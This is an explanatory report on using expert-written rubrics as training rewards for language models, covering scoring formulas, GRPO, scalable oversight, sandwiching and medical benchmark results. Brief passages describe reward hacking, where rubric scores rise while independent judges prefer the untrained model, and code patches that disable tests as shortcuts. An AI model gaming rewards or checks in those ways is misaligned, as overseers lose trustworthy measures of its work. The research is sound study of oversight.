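# Expert-written rubrics as a training reward: scalable oversight, or a tool for models still below expert level?

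## How expert rubrics become a reward, and what scalable oversight asks for

Rubric-based reinforcement learning trains language models on tasks that have no answer key. In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, a scoring procedure gives each one a number (the reward), and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Scoring is simple for a maths problem with a known solution or a program that passes or fails its tests. It is harder for medical advice or a research plan, because a good answer has to be accurate, complete, relevant and safe, and two good answers may have almost no sentences in common.

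The usual workaround has been a reward model, a second model that learns from people's choices between pairs of answers and then rates new answers by itself. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out that such models need many comparisons and tend to overfit superficial features such as answer length. They propose scoring answers against a checklist instead.

Teachers have long marked essays with rubrics, and the word comes from educational measurement. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, a survey of rubrics for language models by Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), defines a rubric as a structured set of explicit criteria that a marker can check independently and reproducibly. Some rubrics apply the same general standards to every task. This report is about per-item rubrics, in which an expert writes a list of weighted criteria for grading answers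 to one specific prompt.

Once the list exists, it can be used to grade any number of answers without the expert. It is less clear whether such rubrics can supervise a model that is better than the experts who wrote them, or whether they only pass on expert knowledge with little expert time, for as long as the model still has something to learn from experts. The answer depends a good deal on how the rubrics are turned into a reward.

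### From a checklist to a score

Suppose someone with severe chest pain asks a chatbot how many painkillers they may take. Before the chatbot answers, a physician writes a rubric with four criteria. An answer earns 5 points for urging the person to seek emergency care, 3 for asking how long the pain has lasted, and 2 for stating a dose limit. It loses 4 points for ordering a needless test.

A second language model, the judge, reads each answer alongside the rubric and marks every criterion as met or not met. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give the judge all the criteria in one call and ask for a short explanation with each verdict. *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards* (2026) describes a system that calls the judge once per criterion. Gunjal and colleagues also tried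 having the judge read the whole rubric and give the answer a single rating from 1 to 10, instead of adding up the results for each criterion.

Where there is adding up, the formula in Mahmoud and colleagues turns the marks into a reward R like this:

R = [ Σ₍w>0₎ w·g + Σ₍w<0₎ |w|·(1 − g) ] / Σ |w|

Here w is the weight of a criterion, and g is 1 if the judge finds that the criterion holds for the answer and 0 otherwise. The first sum adds the weights of the good things the answer does, and the second adds the absolute values of the weights of the bad things it avoids. Dividing by the sum of the absolute values of all the weights puts the result between 0 and 1.

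For the chest-pain rubric, that total is 5 + 3 + 2 + 4 = 14. If an answer urges emergency referral and orders no test, but does nothing else on the list, it scores (5 + 4)/14, or 9/14. An answer that never mentions emergency care, but asks how long the pain has lasted, states a dose limit and orders no test, gets the same score, (3 + 2 + 4)/14.

Few physicians would call those two answers equally good. The author could have prevented the tie by giving the referral a weight of 6, which would make the scores 10/15 and 9/15, but would have had to anticipate the clash before seeing either answer. The formula also gives a blank reply 4/14, because it orders no test.

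*RuACT* (2026), which trains small models on medical and scientific questions, uses a slightly different scale. It subtracts the weight of a fault when the fault occurs and divides by the positive weights alone, so both answers above would get 5/10. The scores change, but the order of the answers stays the same. The effect on training is also the same, because the training algorithm rescales the scores.

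A good part of the evidence about expert rubrics comes from automatically generated imitations of them. Physicians wrote the rubrics for HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations that many of these experiments use for testing. But human-written rubrics are scarce, so Gunjal and colleagues had language models write most of theirs, with 7 to 20 criteria each, from reference answers that stood in for expert guidance. Mahmoud and colleagues also used an automated process to produce their training rubrics. Every weight in those rubrics was positive, so the half of the formula that deals with faults was never used.

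### From a score to a better model

The model in training goes by the name of the policy. Most of the work discussed here trains it with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematical reasoning. For each prompt the policy writes a whole group of answers: 64 in the DeepSeekMath experiments, 16 in those of Gunjal and colleagues. The judge scores them all. The algorithm then works out an "advantage" for each answer:

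advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how spread out the scores are. A positive advantage makes the algorithm raise the probability of every token (a word or piece of a word) in that answer, and a negative one makes it lower them. A further penalty keeps the policy from drifting too far from a reference copy of itself. Older algorithms estimate the average score with a separate model, often about as large as the policy. GRPO uses the group's average instead, which saves a lot of computing. The advantage therefore depends entirely on how an answer compares with the others from the same prompt, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains.

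Suppose a group contains four answers to the chest-pain question: the two that tied at 9/14, a third that does everything right and scores 14/14, and a fourth that does nothing on the list and scores 4/14. The average is 9/14, and the advantages are 0, 0, about +1.4 and about −1.4. Training moves the policy towards the third answer and away from the fourth. The answer that urged emergency care has an advantage of 0, so it doesn't move the policy in either direction, though urging emergency care may be the most important thing any of the weaker answers did.

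Now suppose that all four answers score 9/14. Every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the group contributes nothing to the training. The same happens if they all score 4/14 or 14/14.

This loss isn't rare. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric*, measured it in a set-up where one model alternated between answering prompts and writing the rubrics for them. On 100 fixed prompts, between 27% and 32% of groups had identical rewards at each check up to step 800, and 44% did at step 1,000. A model in training wrote those rubrics, so the exact share may not carry over to rubrics written by experts.

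A single criterion likewise has no effect when every answer in the group scores the same on it. None of the four answers above included the needless test, so removing that criterion from the rubric would leave the advantages unchanged. The algorithm subtracts the group's average, which cancels any constant added to every score. *RuACT* reports how often this happened while a small model (Qwen3-4B) trained on medical questions. In 25.19% of some 123,000 observations, no answer in the group met the criterion, and in another 35.69% every answer did. The criterion distinguished between answers in only the remaining 39% or so. Giving a criterion more weight doesn't help when all the answers score the same on it, because every score still changes by the same amount.

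Very small differences have the opposite problem. Put three answers at 9/14 in a group with one at 10/14, and the best one gets an advantage of about +1.7. That is more than the perfect answer got in the earlier group, where the lead over the average was nearly seven times as large. Dividing by the spread blows up whatever difference remains, whether it reflects quality or a slip by the judge. (The 10/14 could belong to an answer that does all three good things and orders the needless test as well.)

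So a rubric has to describe a good answer correctly and also give the policy's current answers different scores, in the right order. The first design rule of the heart-focused system mentioned above is that the reward should vary whenever answers differ in quality. The 9/14 tie breaks that rule even though the judge made no mistake.

### Too hard to check, or too much to check

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising AI systems whose work people cannot check directly. The phrase covers two rather different situations.

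In one case, the work is too hard for the supervisors. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) address this case in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*. They call for supervision, which may be labels, rewards or critiques, that stays reliable after models reach broadly human-level performance. It has to work even when the model knows things its supervisors don't, or is actively trying to mislead them.

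In the other situation, a competent person could check any single answer, but there are far too few competent people to check them all. Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, distinguish this case from the first and focus on it. They have in mind tasks that only a small group can judge well, or that take prohibitively long to evaluate properly.

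Gunjal and colleagues' medical training set has about 20,000 prompts, so sampling 16 answers to each produces 320,000 answers per pass. A physician who spent five minutes grading each answer would need nearly 27,000 hours, or about thirteen years of full-time work. With rubrics, the physician writes one rubric per prompt instead of grading every answer. That still means writing 20,000 rubrics, but they can be reused for every later pass and every later model.

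It is fairly clear how a rubric could help with volume, but much less clear whether it helps with difficulty. Applying a physician's judgement 320,000 times does not make it any better, and if she can't tell which of two treatments is right, a judge using her criteria has no obvious way to find out.

### Three things an author can be good at

"Better than the expert" is ambiguous, because a rubric author has at least three abilities that need not go together: producing a good answer, recognising a good answer on reading it, and saying in advance what will make an answer good.

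Many people can recognise a fine novel but could never write one. Similarly, an expert may recognise a good answer without being able to state in advance everything that would make it good. The physician with the chest-pain rubric would see at once that the answer urging emergency care is better than the one that asks a question and states a dose limit, yet the weights she chose give both the same score. An answer might also warn that the patient's other medication makes the painkiller dangerous. She would be glad to see that warning, but it earns no points if she didn't think of it when she wrote the rubric.

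*Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) formalizes this by treating the true quality of an answer as a function of latent criteria. It argues that modeling that quality as well as possible requires eliciting all of these criteria. A rubric written beforehand includes only the criteria its author thought of.

Per-item rubrics depend on this third ability to an unusual degree. Gunjal and colleagues want each criterion to be checkable by itself, without outside context or specialist knowledge. That is sensible, since it lets a cheap judge do the marking, but it means the rubric's writer has to supply all the expertise in advance.

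Much of the dispute depends on which of these abilities the policy has surpassed. Suppose it writes better answers than the physician does, but she can still list what a good answer needs. If the policy meets all of those criteria only some of the time, her rubric still scores some of its answers above others, and training can still improve it. If its answers have merits she recognises when she sees them but can't list beforehand, her rubric misses those merits, although she could still pick the better of two finished answers. If she can no longer recognise the better answer either, the work has become too hard to check in the full sense, and her criteria may start to reward the wrong thing without anyone noticing.

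A policy can surpass the rubric's author on some prompts but not others, or on one aspect of an answer but not the rest. A high rubric score alone doesn't show whether it has. Mahmoud and colleagues found runs in which the rubric score rose while judges who didn't use the rubric preferred the model as it was before training.

### How to test oversight while experts can still check it

Supervision beyond expert level is hard to study because nobody can judge whether it worked. Bowman and colleagues take up a workaround called sandwiching, which Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021. It uses a task where the model's ability falls between that of non-experts and that of experts, who know enough to evaluate the model properly.

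The non-experts then try to get reliable work out of the model, using any technique that doesn't rely on the experts or anything the experts have already written. Once the non-experts are satisfied, the experts compare the result with what the model does under their own careful supervision. If it falls short, the researchers revise the technique and start again. For example, people with no clinical training might try to get a language model to give only appropriate medical advice, without consulting a clinician or the medical literature.

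Bowman and colleagues ran a first experiment with two simplifications. Participants could talk to the model but not retrain it, and multiple-choice questions with known answers replaced the experts. Some questions came from MMLU, a collection of exam questions that often require specialist knowledge. The others were about stories of some 5,000 words, and participants had five minutes to answer, which was too little time to read the story. People working with the model scored about 10 percentage points higher than the model alone, and up to 36 points higher than they did unaided.

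The study was small, with five participants per task and 100 questions. The authors excluded one participant from each task for doing too well unaided, since someone who outperforms the model no longer counts as a non-expert. The study shows that such experiments are workable, but it didn't involve writing rubrics or training a model.

The ban on expert help matters a great deal for rubrics. If experts write the criteria and equally qualified experts grade the result, the study measures how well knowledge passes from people to a model. That is useful, but it doesn't test whether people can supervise a model that knows more than they do. To test that, the rubric writers would have to know less than the policy, and better experts would have to be kept out until the end.

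In Ye and Benton's version of sandwiching, which suits their interest in volume, a strong language model stands in for the human expert, and the policy is a much weaker model. A grader about as strong as the policy assigns the rewards during training. The expert also grades a limited number of answers during training, and the aim is to need as few of these grades as possible.

To express how well a method does, Ye and Benton use the performance gap recovered (PGR), a measure they take from Burns and colleagues. It is the share of the distance between a baseline and the best attainable performance that the method closes:

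PGR = (result − baseline) / (ceiling − baseline)

Say a policy scores 60 at baseline, 90 when trained with the best available supervision, and 78 when trained with the cheaper supervision. The PGR is (78 − 60)/(90 − 60) = 18/30 = 0.6, so the cheaper supervision closed 60% of the gap.

What the figure means depends on its two end points. With a ceiling of 100, the same result of 78 would give a PGR of 0.45. In Ye and Benton's experiments, the ceiling is what the policy achieves when it trains directly on the expert's scores, and they stop that training by hand once the policy's answers begin to lose their variety. A PGR of 1 on that scale means that a cheaper signal did as well as constant expert grading. That would be an excellent result for anyone with too few experts, but it wouldn't show that the policy had become better than the experts.

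### Three positions

Few researchers argue directly about what rubrics can do beyond expert level, so the case for each of three positions rests largely on what their experiments imply. One position is that rubrics can train a model to outperform the experts who wrote them, because it is often easier to say what a good answer needs than to write one. A second is that rubrics only pass on what experts already know, and stop helping once the model meets every criterion an expert can think to write down. A third is that saving scarce expert time is itself a form of scalable oversight, whether or not rubrics work beyond expert level.

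## The view that rubrics can train a model past the experts who write them

The optimistic view is that experts can describe a better answer than they would write themselves. A physician replying to a patient may cover only half of what the patient should hear. Given an afternoon, clinical guidelines and the help of two colleagues, she might list nearly all of it as criteria. If a model then learns to meet the whole list, its answers will be better than hers by her own standards.

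Rubrics can train a model past the experts who write them only if checking an answer is easier than producing one. The experts also have to put more into the rubric than any one of them would put into an answer, and the model has to satisfy all the criteria at once. Few researchers state the whole argument, but several experiments provide evidence about parts of it.

### Checking compared with producing

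A sudoku that takes an hour to fill in may take only a minute to check. Researchers call this difference in difficulty the generator-verifier gap. Where the gap is wide, a supervisor can reward good answers that she couldn't have written, so training doesn't have to stop at her own level.

A rubric uses the gap best when its criteria name a property and leave open how to achieve it. Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) give an example from research planning in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, where the task is to design a system that improves the documentation language models read before using software tools. One criterion requires the system to run without manual intervention, and another requires it to handle many tools without a big rise in cost. Many designs could meet both criteria, including some that the rubric's author never thought of.

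Open criteria like these demand more of the judge. "States a dose limit" is easy to mark. "States the safest dose limit for this patient" could reward knowledge that the physician lacks, but only if the judge can tell which limit is safest. Gunjal and colleagues advise that marking should not require specialist knowledge, which favours the first wording.

*Agentic Rubrics* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, 2026), from researchers at the data company Scale, makes the clearest claim that rubrics can serve as oversight. It calls its method for checking computer code "a scalable oversight mechanism". A language-model agent, rather than a human expert, writes the rubrics. The agent explores the code repository and then writes a weighted checklist for a proposed change (a patch). The criteria cover whether the patch edits the right files, meets the stated requirements, avoids shortcuts such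 as disabling tests, and will run. A separate judge marks each criterion as pass or fail without running any code.

To test the method, the researchers had two models each write 16 patches for each of 500 programming problems, then used the rubric scores to pick one patch per problem. The better model's chosen patches solved 54.2% of the problems, 4 percentage points more than when a classifier trained to spot good patches made the choice. About 89% of the time, a random patch that passed the real tests had a higher rubric score than a random patch that failed them.

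Access to the repository accounts for part of this success. When the agent wrote its rubrics from the problem description alone, the results fell by 4.0 points for one model's patches and by 1.4 for the other's. Raghavendra and colleagues also report that writing the rubrics took a frontier model, but a lightweight model could apply them almost as well as a frontier one, which makes grading cheaper. This is weaker evidence that a model can surpass the rubrics' author, because the model that wrote the rubrics was stronger than the models that wrote the patches. The experiment also used the rubrics to choose among finished patches, not to train a model.

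### What several authors know between them

Someone who writes a rubric has advantages over someone who answers the same question at work. She can take days over it, consult references and ask colleagues what she has missed. *HealthBench Professional* (Soskin Hicks, Trofimov and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI's test of medical models on tasks that clinicians bring to ChatGPT, used a procedure of this kind. At least three physicians worked on each rubric, over three phases. According to OpenMFM's teaching slides on the test, also titled *HealthBench Professional* (2026), one physician writes the conversation and the rubric, another reviews them, and a final round settles ambiguities.

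A rubric written by several authors might cover more than any one author's answer would. Suppose a good answer to some question should do 20 things, and each of three authors, working independently, would think of each thing with probability 0.6. One author's answer would do 20 × 0.6 = 12 of them on average. All three authors would miss a given item with probability 0.4³ = 0.064, so a rubric that combined all their ideas would contain 20 × 0.936 ≈ 18.7 of the 20 items on average.

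A policy that meets the whole rubric then does nearly 19 things where each author would have done 12. The chance that a given author would do all 20 unaided is 0.6 to the power of 20, or about 1 in 27,000. The policy beats each author working alone, even though each item came from at least one of them, but it does not beat the three working together with their notes.

The calculation overstates the benefit of pooling because it assumes that the authors' omissions are independent. Experts in one field share textbooks, guidelines and habits, so they tend to forget the same things. If each author thinks of ten well-known items with probability 0.9 each and ten obscure ones with probability 0.3 each, an author still averages 12 items, but the three together now average 10 × 0.999 + 10 × 0.657, or about 16.6. If all three know the same 12 items and miss the same 8, pooling adds nothing.

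The rubric's coverage also depends on how the authors choose its criteria. If they keep a criterion only when at least two of the three thought of it unprompted, and they work independently, each criterion has a 0.648 probability of being included. The rubric then contains about 13 items, only slightly more than one author would list alone. To get to nearly 19, each author has to recognize that a colleague's suggestion is good even though she didn't think of it herself. She also has to reject her colleagues' mistakes, since pooling collects those too.

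The argument therefore depends on experts recognising more than they can come up with themselves. Physicians used this ability when they reviewed colleagues' drafts for HealthBench Professional. But someone reviewing a draft may add fewer new items than someone starting from scratch, so the real gain is probably smaller than the formula gives for three independent authors.

Even a complete rubric is of little use if the policy can't meet all of it, but training can help because the policy can learn different strengths from different answers. For example, a rubric might have four equally weighted criteria, A to D, and the policy might write a group of four answers. One meets A and B, another C and D, the third only A, and the fourth only C. The scores are 2/4, 2/4, 1/4 and 1/4, which gives advantages of +1, +1, −1 and −1. Training therefore makes the first two answers more likely. As their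 strengths become more common, the policy may begin to write answers that meet all four criteria, although nobody has shown it such an answer.

Rubrics won't always train a model past the experts who write them. Criteria can conflict, as completeness and brevity do, and a policy that never meets a criterion can't learn to meet it from comparisons within a group of its own answers. When rubrics do succeed, they have an advantage over imitation, because a model that learns by imitating expert answers has only those answers to aim at, including their omissions.

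### A judge no stronger than the policy

Goel and colleagues, most of them at Meta, tested whether a rubric can improve a model when the judge is no more capable than the model. They trained models to write research plans. Carrying out each plan to test it would be far too slow and, in medicine, could be dangerous.

The rubrics came from published papers. For each paper, one language model (Llama-4-Maverick) described the problem that the researchers had faced, without giving away the solution. It then listed 15 things that a valid plan must do, and a second model (Claude-4-Sonnet) cut the list to 10. For machine learning, this gave 6,872 training problems. Experts supplied the knowledge by writing the papers, but they didn't write the rubrics. Researchers also finish a paper after they know how the study turned out, so the rubrics contain hindsight that someone planning the study would lack.

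The policy was Qwen3-30B, a fairly small open model, and the judge was a copy of it that stayed fixed throughout training. Only the judge was given the rubric and a reference solution. Goel and colleagues call the rubric "privileged information" and say it creates a generator-verifier gap. The two models start out equally able, but checking a plan against a list of requirements is easier than guessing the requirements.

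For each criterion, the judge looked for violations of seven general guidelines, which cover problems such as vagueness, overlooked flaws and needless cost. A criterion counted as met only if the judge found no violation. The reward was the share of criteria met, minus 1 if the plan ran over 750 words or was in the wrong format.

Twenty-five machine-learning experts then compared plans from the trained model with plans from the original one. Three experts judged each of 100 research problems, spending 45 minutes per comparison, or 225 hours in total. They preferred the trained model's plan 70% of the time and gave its plans an average score of 7.89 out of 10, compared with 7.31 for the original model's. They also judged 84% of the rubric items to be at least necessary for a good plan.

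The improvement was uneven. The trained model won 77% of comparisons on meeting the stated requirements and 73% on soundness, but only 44% on clarity and 36% on feasibility. Its plans had become more thorough and more complicated. The researchers attributed this to the judge, which was poor at detecting when a plan took more effort than necessary.

The experts also often disagreed with one another. All three preferred the same plan in only 33 of the 100 cases, and in 31 of those they preferred the trained model's. If each expert had a 70% chance of preferring the trained model's plan, independently of the problem and of the other two experts, the expected result would be about 34 unanimous verdicts for the trained model and 3 against. The overall preference is clear, but the experts' ability to recognise the better of two particular plans looks unreliable, and the argument about pooling depends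 on that ability being fairly reliable.

The ablations, in which the researchers removed one part of the method at a time, help to show where the gains came from. They used a smaller policy, Qwen3-4B, with Claude-4-Sonnet marking the results:

| Version | Rubric items met |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B before training | 12.0% |
| Trained to imitate the reference solutions | 3.4% |
| The reference solutions themselves | 24.1% |
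| Rubric training, with the 4B model as its own judge | 21.7% |
| Rubric training, with the 30B model as judge | 29.7% |
| The same, with general guidelines but no specific rubrics | 20.9% |
| The same, with specific rubrics but no general guidelines | 19.8% |

Imitation made the model much worse, while rubrics more than doubled its score. The best version also beat the reference solutions, which Llama-4-Maverick had written with access to both the paper and the rubric. This is weak evidence that a policy can overtake the author of its rubric, because Goel and colleagues found that the reference solutions were vague and left out important details. The policy also beat them only with a larger model as judge, and after the researchers had dropped the usual penalty for drifting away from the starting model. When the 4B model judged itself, it improved a lot but still scored below the reference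 solutions.

About half of the gain, from 12.0% to 20.9%, came without any specific rubric. The seven guidelines are things any competent researcher would say about any plan, so that half did not depend on expert knowledge of the particular problem. The specific criteria account for the rest, which is still sizeable.

Although stronger models gave no rewards in the main experiment, one wrote the rubrics and another filtered them. Claude-4-Sonnet then helped the researchers decide when to stop training, because the judge's scores kept rising after the stronger model's evaluations stopped showing improvement. Goel and colleagues point out that a laboratory training a frontier model would need human experts for such checks, since no stronger model would be available.

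On plans for medical research and for recent preprints in other fields, the evidence comes from a jury of three frontier models instead of human experts. The paper's abstract gives relative gains of 12–22%, and its results section gives 10–15%. In absolute terms the gains are modest. On computer science preprints, the original 30B model met 31.7% of the rubric items, the best of the trained models met 35.7%, and GPT-5-Thinking, a much stronger model from 2025, met 49.3%. (GPT-5-Thinking was one of the jurors, but the pattern held without its votes.)

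So a policy can improve with a judge no stronger than itself, provided the judge has a good list of criteria. The study doesn't show a model outperforming experts, and it didn't compare any of the plans with expert-written ones. Goel and colleagues suggest that the training may mostly bring out planning abilities the model already had.

### How experts score on rubrics that experts wrote

A more direct test is to have experts answer the questions and to grade their answers with the same rubrics. If experts score close to 100, a policy that meets the rubric can at best match them. If they score much lower, the rubric sets a standard that they don't reach in their own answers.

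Soskin Hicks and colleagues collected physicians' answers to all 525 tasks in HealthBench Professional. Each physician had relevant specialist knowledge, unlimited time and access to the web, but no AI. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports the overall scores, and OpenMFM breaks them down by type of task:

| Type of task | Physicians | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in ChatGPT for Clinicians |
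|---|---|---|---|
| Care consultation | 42.7 | about 51 | 51.0 |
| Writing and documentation | 32.1 | 34.6 | 64.1 |
| Medical research | 56.3 | 58.1 | 67.0 |
| All tasks | 43.7 | 48.1 | 59.0 |

Specialist physicians with no time limit earned less than half the available points under criteria other physicians wrote. OpenAI's product for clinicians scored about 15 points higher. The scoring deducts points for answers longer than 2,000 characters, so length alone can't explain the product's higher score.

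Over half of the lead comes from writing and documentation, which makes up only 27% of the tasks. Drafting a referral letter or summarizing a patient's notes takes patience and completeness as much as medical insight, and boredom doesn't make a language model less thorough. This fits the idea that a policy can meet many criteria together where a person lets some of them slip. It is weaker evidence about difficult judgements. On hard cases from ordinary clinical use, OpenMFM reports no statistically significant difference between the system and the physicians.

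One reason for caution about the comparison is that, as The Decoder notes, OpenAI built the test and ran its own models on it. Another is that the judge was GPT-5.4, the model that scored highest, and it might favour answers that resemble its own. But OpenAI deliberately chose tasks that were hard for its recent models, which should have lowered those models' scores more than the physicians'.

Having physicians do the scoring would remove the worry about the judge. *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (2026) has suitable data from seven earlier studies, in which 11 physicians used rubrics to score answers by 160 clinicians and 9 AI models. The collection contains 9,217 of these scores and serves mainly to test how well model judges agree with physicians.

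Newer models have since scored higher on HealthBench Professional. In *InclusionMed*, the InclusionMed Collaboration (2026) independently reran the test with eight answers per task from each model. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored at least 55 in every category of specialty, skill, stage of care and body system. The rerun included no new answers from physicians, so the physicians' earlier score of 43.7 is only a rough comparison. GPT-6 Astra earned only 76% of the weighted points for medical accuracy and 74% of those for gathering information, so it still has room to improve against the rubrics.

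The physicians may have scored low because they left out things they would have included if reminded, or because they disagreed with the rubric's writers about what the answer needed. In the first case, the rubric sets a higher standard than the experts can meet in practice. In the second, the model is partly just better at predicting what rubric writers favor.

A study without per-item rubrics helps separate the two. In OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026), physicians again wrote answers with unlimited time and the internet but no AI. A separate panel of physicians compared these with answers from several models on general qualities such as accuracy, completeness and helpfulness for health decisions. Across 3,500 reviewed answers, the panel rated GPT-5.5 Instant's answers above the physicians'. The panel also found that the model less often missed warning signs or failed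 to ask for context it needed.

Other physicians also preferred the model's answers, which would be unexpected if the physicians had lost points only because of a disagreement over criteria. This makes the first explanation more likely, although the study comes from a product announcement by the company that makes the model. It also suggests that physicians can recognise answers that are better than those they write, which must be true for the optimistic position to hold.

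### Better than experts write, but not than they can recognise

None of these medical results shows that rubrics made the models better than physicians. Soskin Hicks and colleagues used the rubrics in HealthBench Professional to grade models, not to train them. The scores do show that training on such rubrics has room to work, because a model that writes as well as the specialists, and so scores about 44, could still gain more than half of the points on the scale. Those points are for things that physicians agreed, after review, would make an answer better.

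The optimistic position looks right in the sense that a policy could learn to give answers that physicians prefer to their own, judged by criteria that physicians wrote. This could be a large improvement for a patient who would otherwise get an average answer from a tired doctor.

But those criteria include only what physicians can recognise as good. Suppose all physicians believe drug A works better than drug B for a certain group of patients, but drug B would in fact save more lives. Three authors will put drug A in the rubric, a fourth will agree, and an answer that recommends drug B will lose points. More time and more colleagues don't help, because every physician shares the mistake. The panel in OpenAI's study would probably mark the better answer down too.

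Kaul and Khurshid (2026), in *Position*, make a broader version of this objection. They argue that medical AI is too often trained and tested as if human opinion were the truth about treatments, which makes performance above any human expert hard to achieve "or even recognize". Their criticism also covers clinical guidelines and other summaries of the evidence, since people write those too. They recommend using the outcomes of real patients, from trials and databases of medical records.

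A defender of rubrics could answer with an open criterion, such as "recommends the treatment with the best survival for patients like this one". The author could write this without knowing which treatment that is, but the judge would have to identify it, and if it has only the guidelines to go on, it will also choose drug A. To reward the right answer, it would need the kind of outcome data that Kaul and Khurshid have in mind. They want medical AI to help write clinical guidelines one day, instead of only reading them. A rubric that relies on the existing guidelines would penalize a model for correcting a mistake in them.

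## The view that rubrics only pass on what experts already know

On the sceptical view, a rubric-based reward leaves out anything the experts don't know or don't write down, and it repeats their mistakes. Physicians who share a mistaken belief about a drug, for example, will write it into every rubric they produce. Training on a rubric can therefore bring a policy up to the standard the experts wrote down, which may be very useful, but no further.

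Reinforcement-learning researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton make a general version of this argument in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), quoted here from reading notes on the essay. They argue that when an expert's opinion of an action decides its reward, performance usually hits an "impenetrable ceiling", because the agent can't discover strategies that people undervalue. They would rather base rewards on what the action does in the world. Their argument should apply more strongly to rubrics, because a rubric's author has to decide what to reward before seeing any answer, while the expert they describe sees each action before judging it.

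### What the reward leaves out

Two answers with the same marks get the same reward, whatever else they contain.

In an invented example, a tenant asks how to get her deposit back, and a lawyer writes a 10-point rubric for grading answers. An answer earns 4 points for telling her to demand the money in writing, 3 for explaining which deductions the landlord may make, and 3 for stating that she has two years to sue.

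One answer does all three and scores 10/10. A second does the same and also works out that the landlord never registered the deposit, which in this invented jurisdiction doubles what the tenant can claim, but it still scores 10/10. A third spots the missing registration but leaves out the deductions, so it scores 7/10. The lawyer would have been delighted by the point about registration, but it earns no points because she didn't think of it. Training favours the first answer over the third, though the third may be worth more to the tenant.

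Now suppose that the legislature extended the time limit to three years last spring and the lawyer missed the news. In a group of four otherwise perfect answers, two give the old limit of two years and score 10/10, and two give the new limit of three years and score 7/10. The advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1, so training makes the outdated limit more likely. The model will then wrongly tell a tenant who asks after two and a half years that she is too late.

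Real rubrics contain criteria that could penalize a well-argued answer for differing from the reference answer. Gunjal and colleagues print a rubric about a patient with dangerously acidic blood. A standard formula gives a dose of 780 milliequivalents of sodium bicarbonate, but the reference answer recommends only about 150 in the first four hours, to avoid overcorrection. The rubric gives 5 of its 22 positive points for recommending about 150. An answer that argued well for a different cautious dose would lose those points.

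Mehta, Panavas and colleagues (2026), in *ComplexConstraints and Beyond*, advise rubric writers to put the correct answer into any factual criterion, so that the judge can check a response against it instead of relying on memory. This makes the marking more reliable, but it also ties the reward to what the rubric writer believed.

*Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* gives a chemistry example of what it considers an unrewarded merit. The prompt asks how to test for carbon dioxide, and the rubric gives 9 points for mentioning that limewater turns milky. One answer adds that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide, which is wrong because sulphur dioxide also turns limewater milky. The paper treats this addition as a good quality that "will be overlooked by the algorithm". The rubric doesn't penalise the error either.

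The same paper puts a bound on how far such omissions can distort training. Let U be the true quality of an answer and R its rubric reward:

U = Σ₍stated₎ w·g + Σ₍unstated₎ w·g

R = Σ₍stated₎ w·g

The symbols w and g mean the same as before. Call the direction in which training would move the policy d_U if it used the true quality, and d_R if it used the rubric. Then:

‖d_U − d_R‖ ≤ √E[‖∇ log π‖²] × Σ₍unstated₎ |w|

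The first factor on the right measures how sharply the probabilities of the policy's answers change when the model changes slightly. The second is the total weight of everything the author left out. If the author left nothing out, the two directions are the same.

The omissions can distort training by at most this much, and may distort it less. Merits that the rubric leaves out can also improve if answers that meet its criteria tend to have those merits too, but the reward doesn't ensure this.

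In their survey, Chen and colleagues cite a broader result that for any finite, fixed set of criteria, there is some true measure of quality that the set completely fails to capture. This is less damaging to rubrics than it sounds, because the result doesn't show that anybody cares about that measure.

Rubrics written by language models have the same limit. *DR Tulu* (2025), a paper on training models to research questions and write up what they find, points out that a rubric written from memory can only draw on what the model that wrote it knows. It also doesn't adapt when the policy finds new evidence.

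### Why passing on knowledge is still worth a lot

Someone who doubts that rubrics can take a model past expert level may still think they are an excellent way to bring it up to that level. *Rubrics as Rewards*, which Gunjal and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, gives good reason to think so.

They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on their medical prompts and, separately, on about 20,000 science prompts, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. For comparison, they trained the same model with a judge that rated each answer from 1 to 10 without a rubric, which they call direct Likert scoring. Their best rubric method did up to 31% better than this on HealthBench and up to 7% better on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions. Both figures are relative, so a rise from 20 points to 26.2 would count as 31%.

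The smaller gain, on GPQA-Diamond, is in one way more reassuring. That benchmark has an answer key, so the policy can't have improved on it merely by learning what rubric judges reward. Training with the same few generic criteria for every prompt worked less well, and the researchers think this is because generic criteria miss requirements specific to each prompt.

In a second experiment, they trained on about 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested on 1,000 others:

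| What the model trained on | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Expert answers, which it learned to imitate | 20.4% |
| Ratings from 1 to 10, with no rubric | 23.9% |
| Ratings from 1 to 10, by comparison with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubrics that a model wrote without reference answers | 32.0% |
| Rubrics that physicians wrote | 34.8% |
| Rubrics that a model wrote from reference answers | 35.9% |

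Access to the reference answers added 3.9 points to the model-written rubrics, so the expert knowledge in those answers helped. Rubrics also conveyed that knowledge much better than imitation, which did worst of all. Gunjal and colleagues describe even their weakest rubric method as significantly better than rating against a reference answer, but its lead is only 0.3 points.

Rubrics written by physicians did no better than rubrics a model derived from reference answers. Whether a rubric contains expert knowledge may matter more than who writes it. In *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, human-written rubrics beat model-written ones on 7 of 9 measures, but that model had no reference answers to work from.

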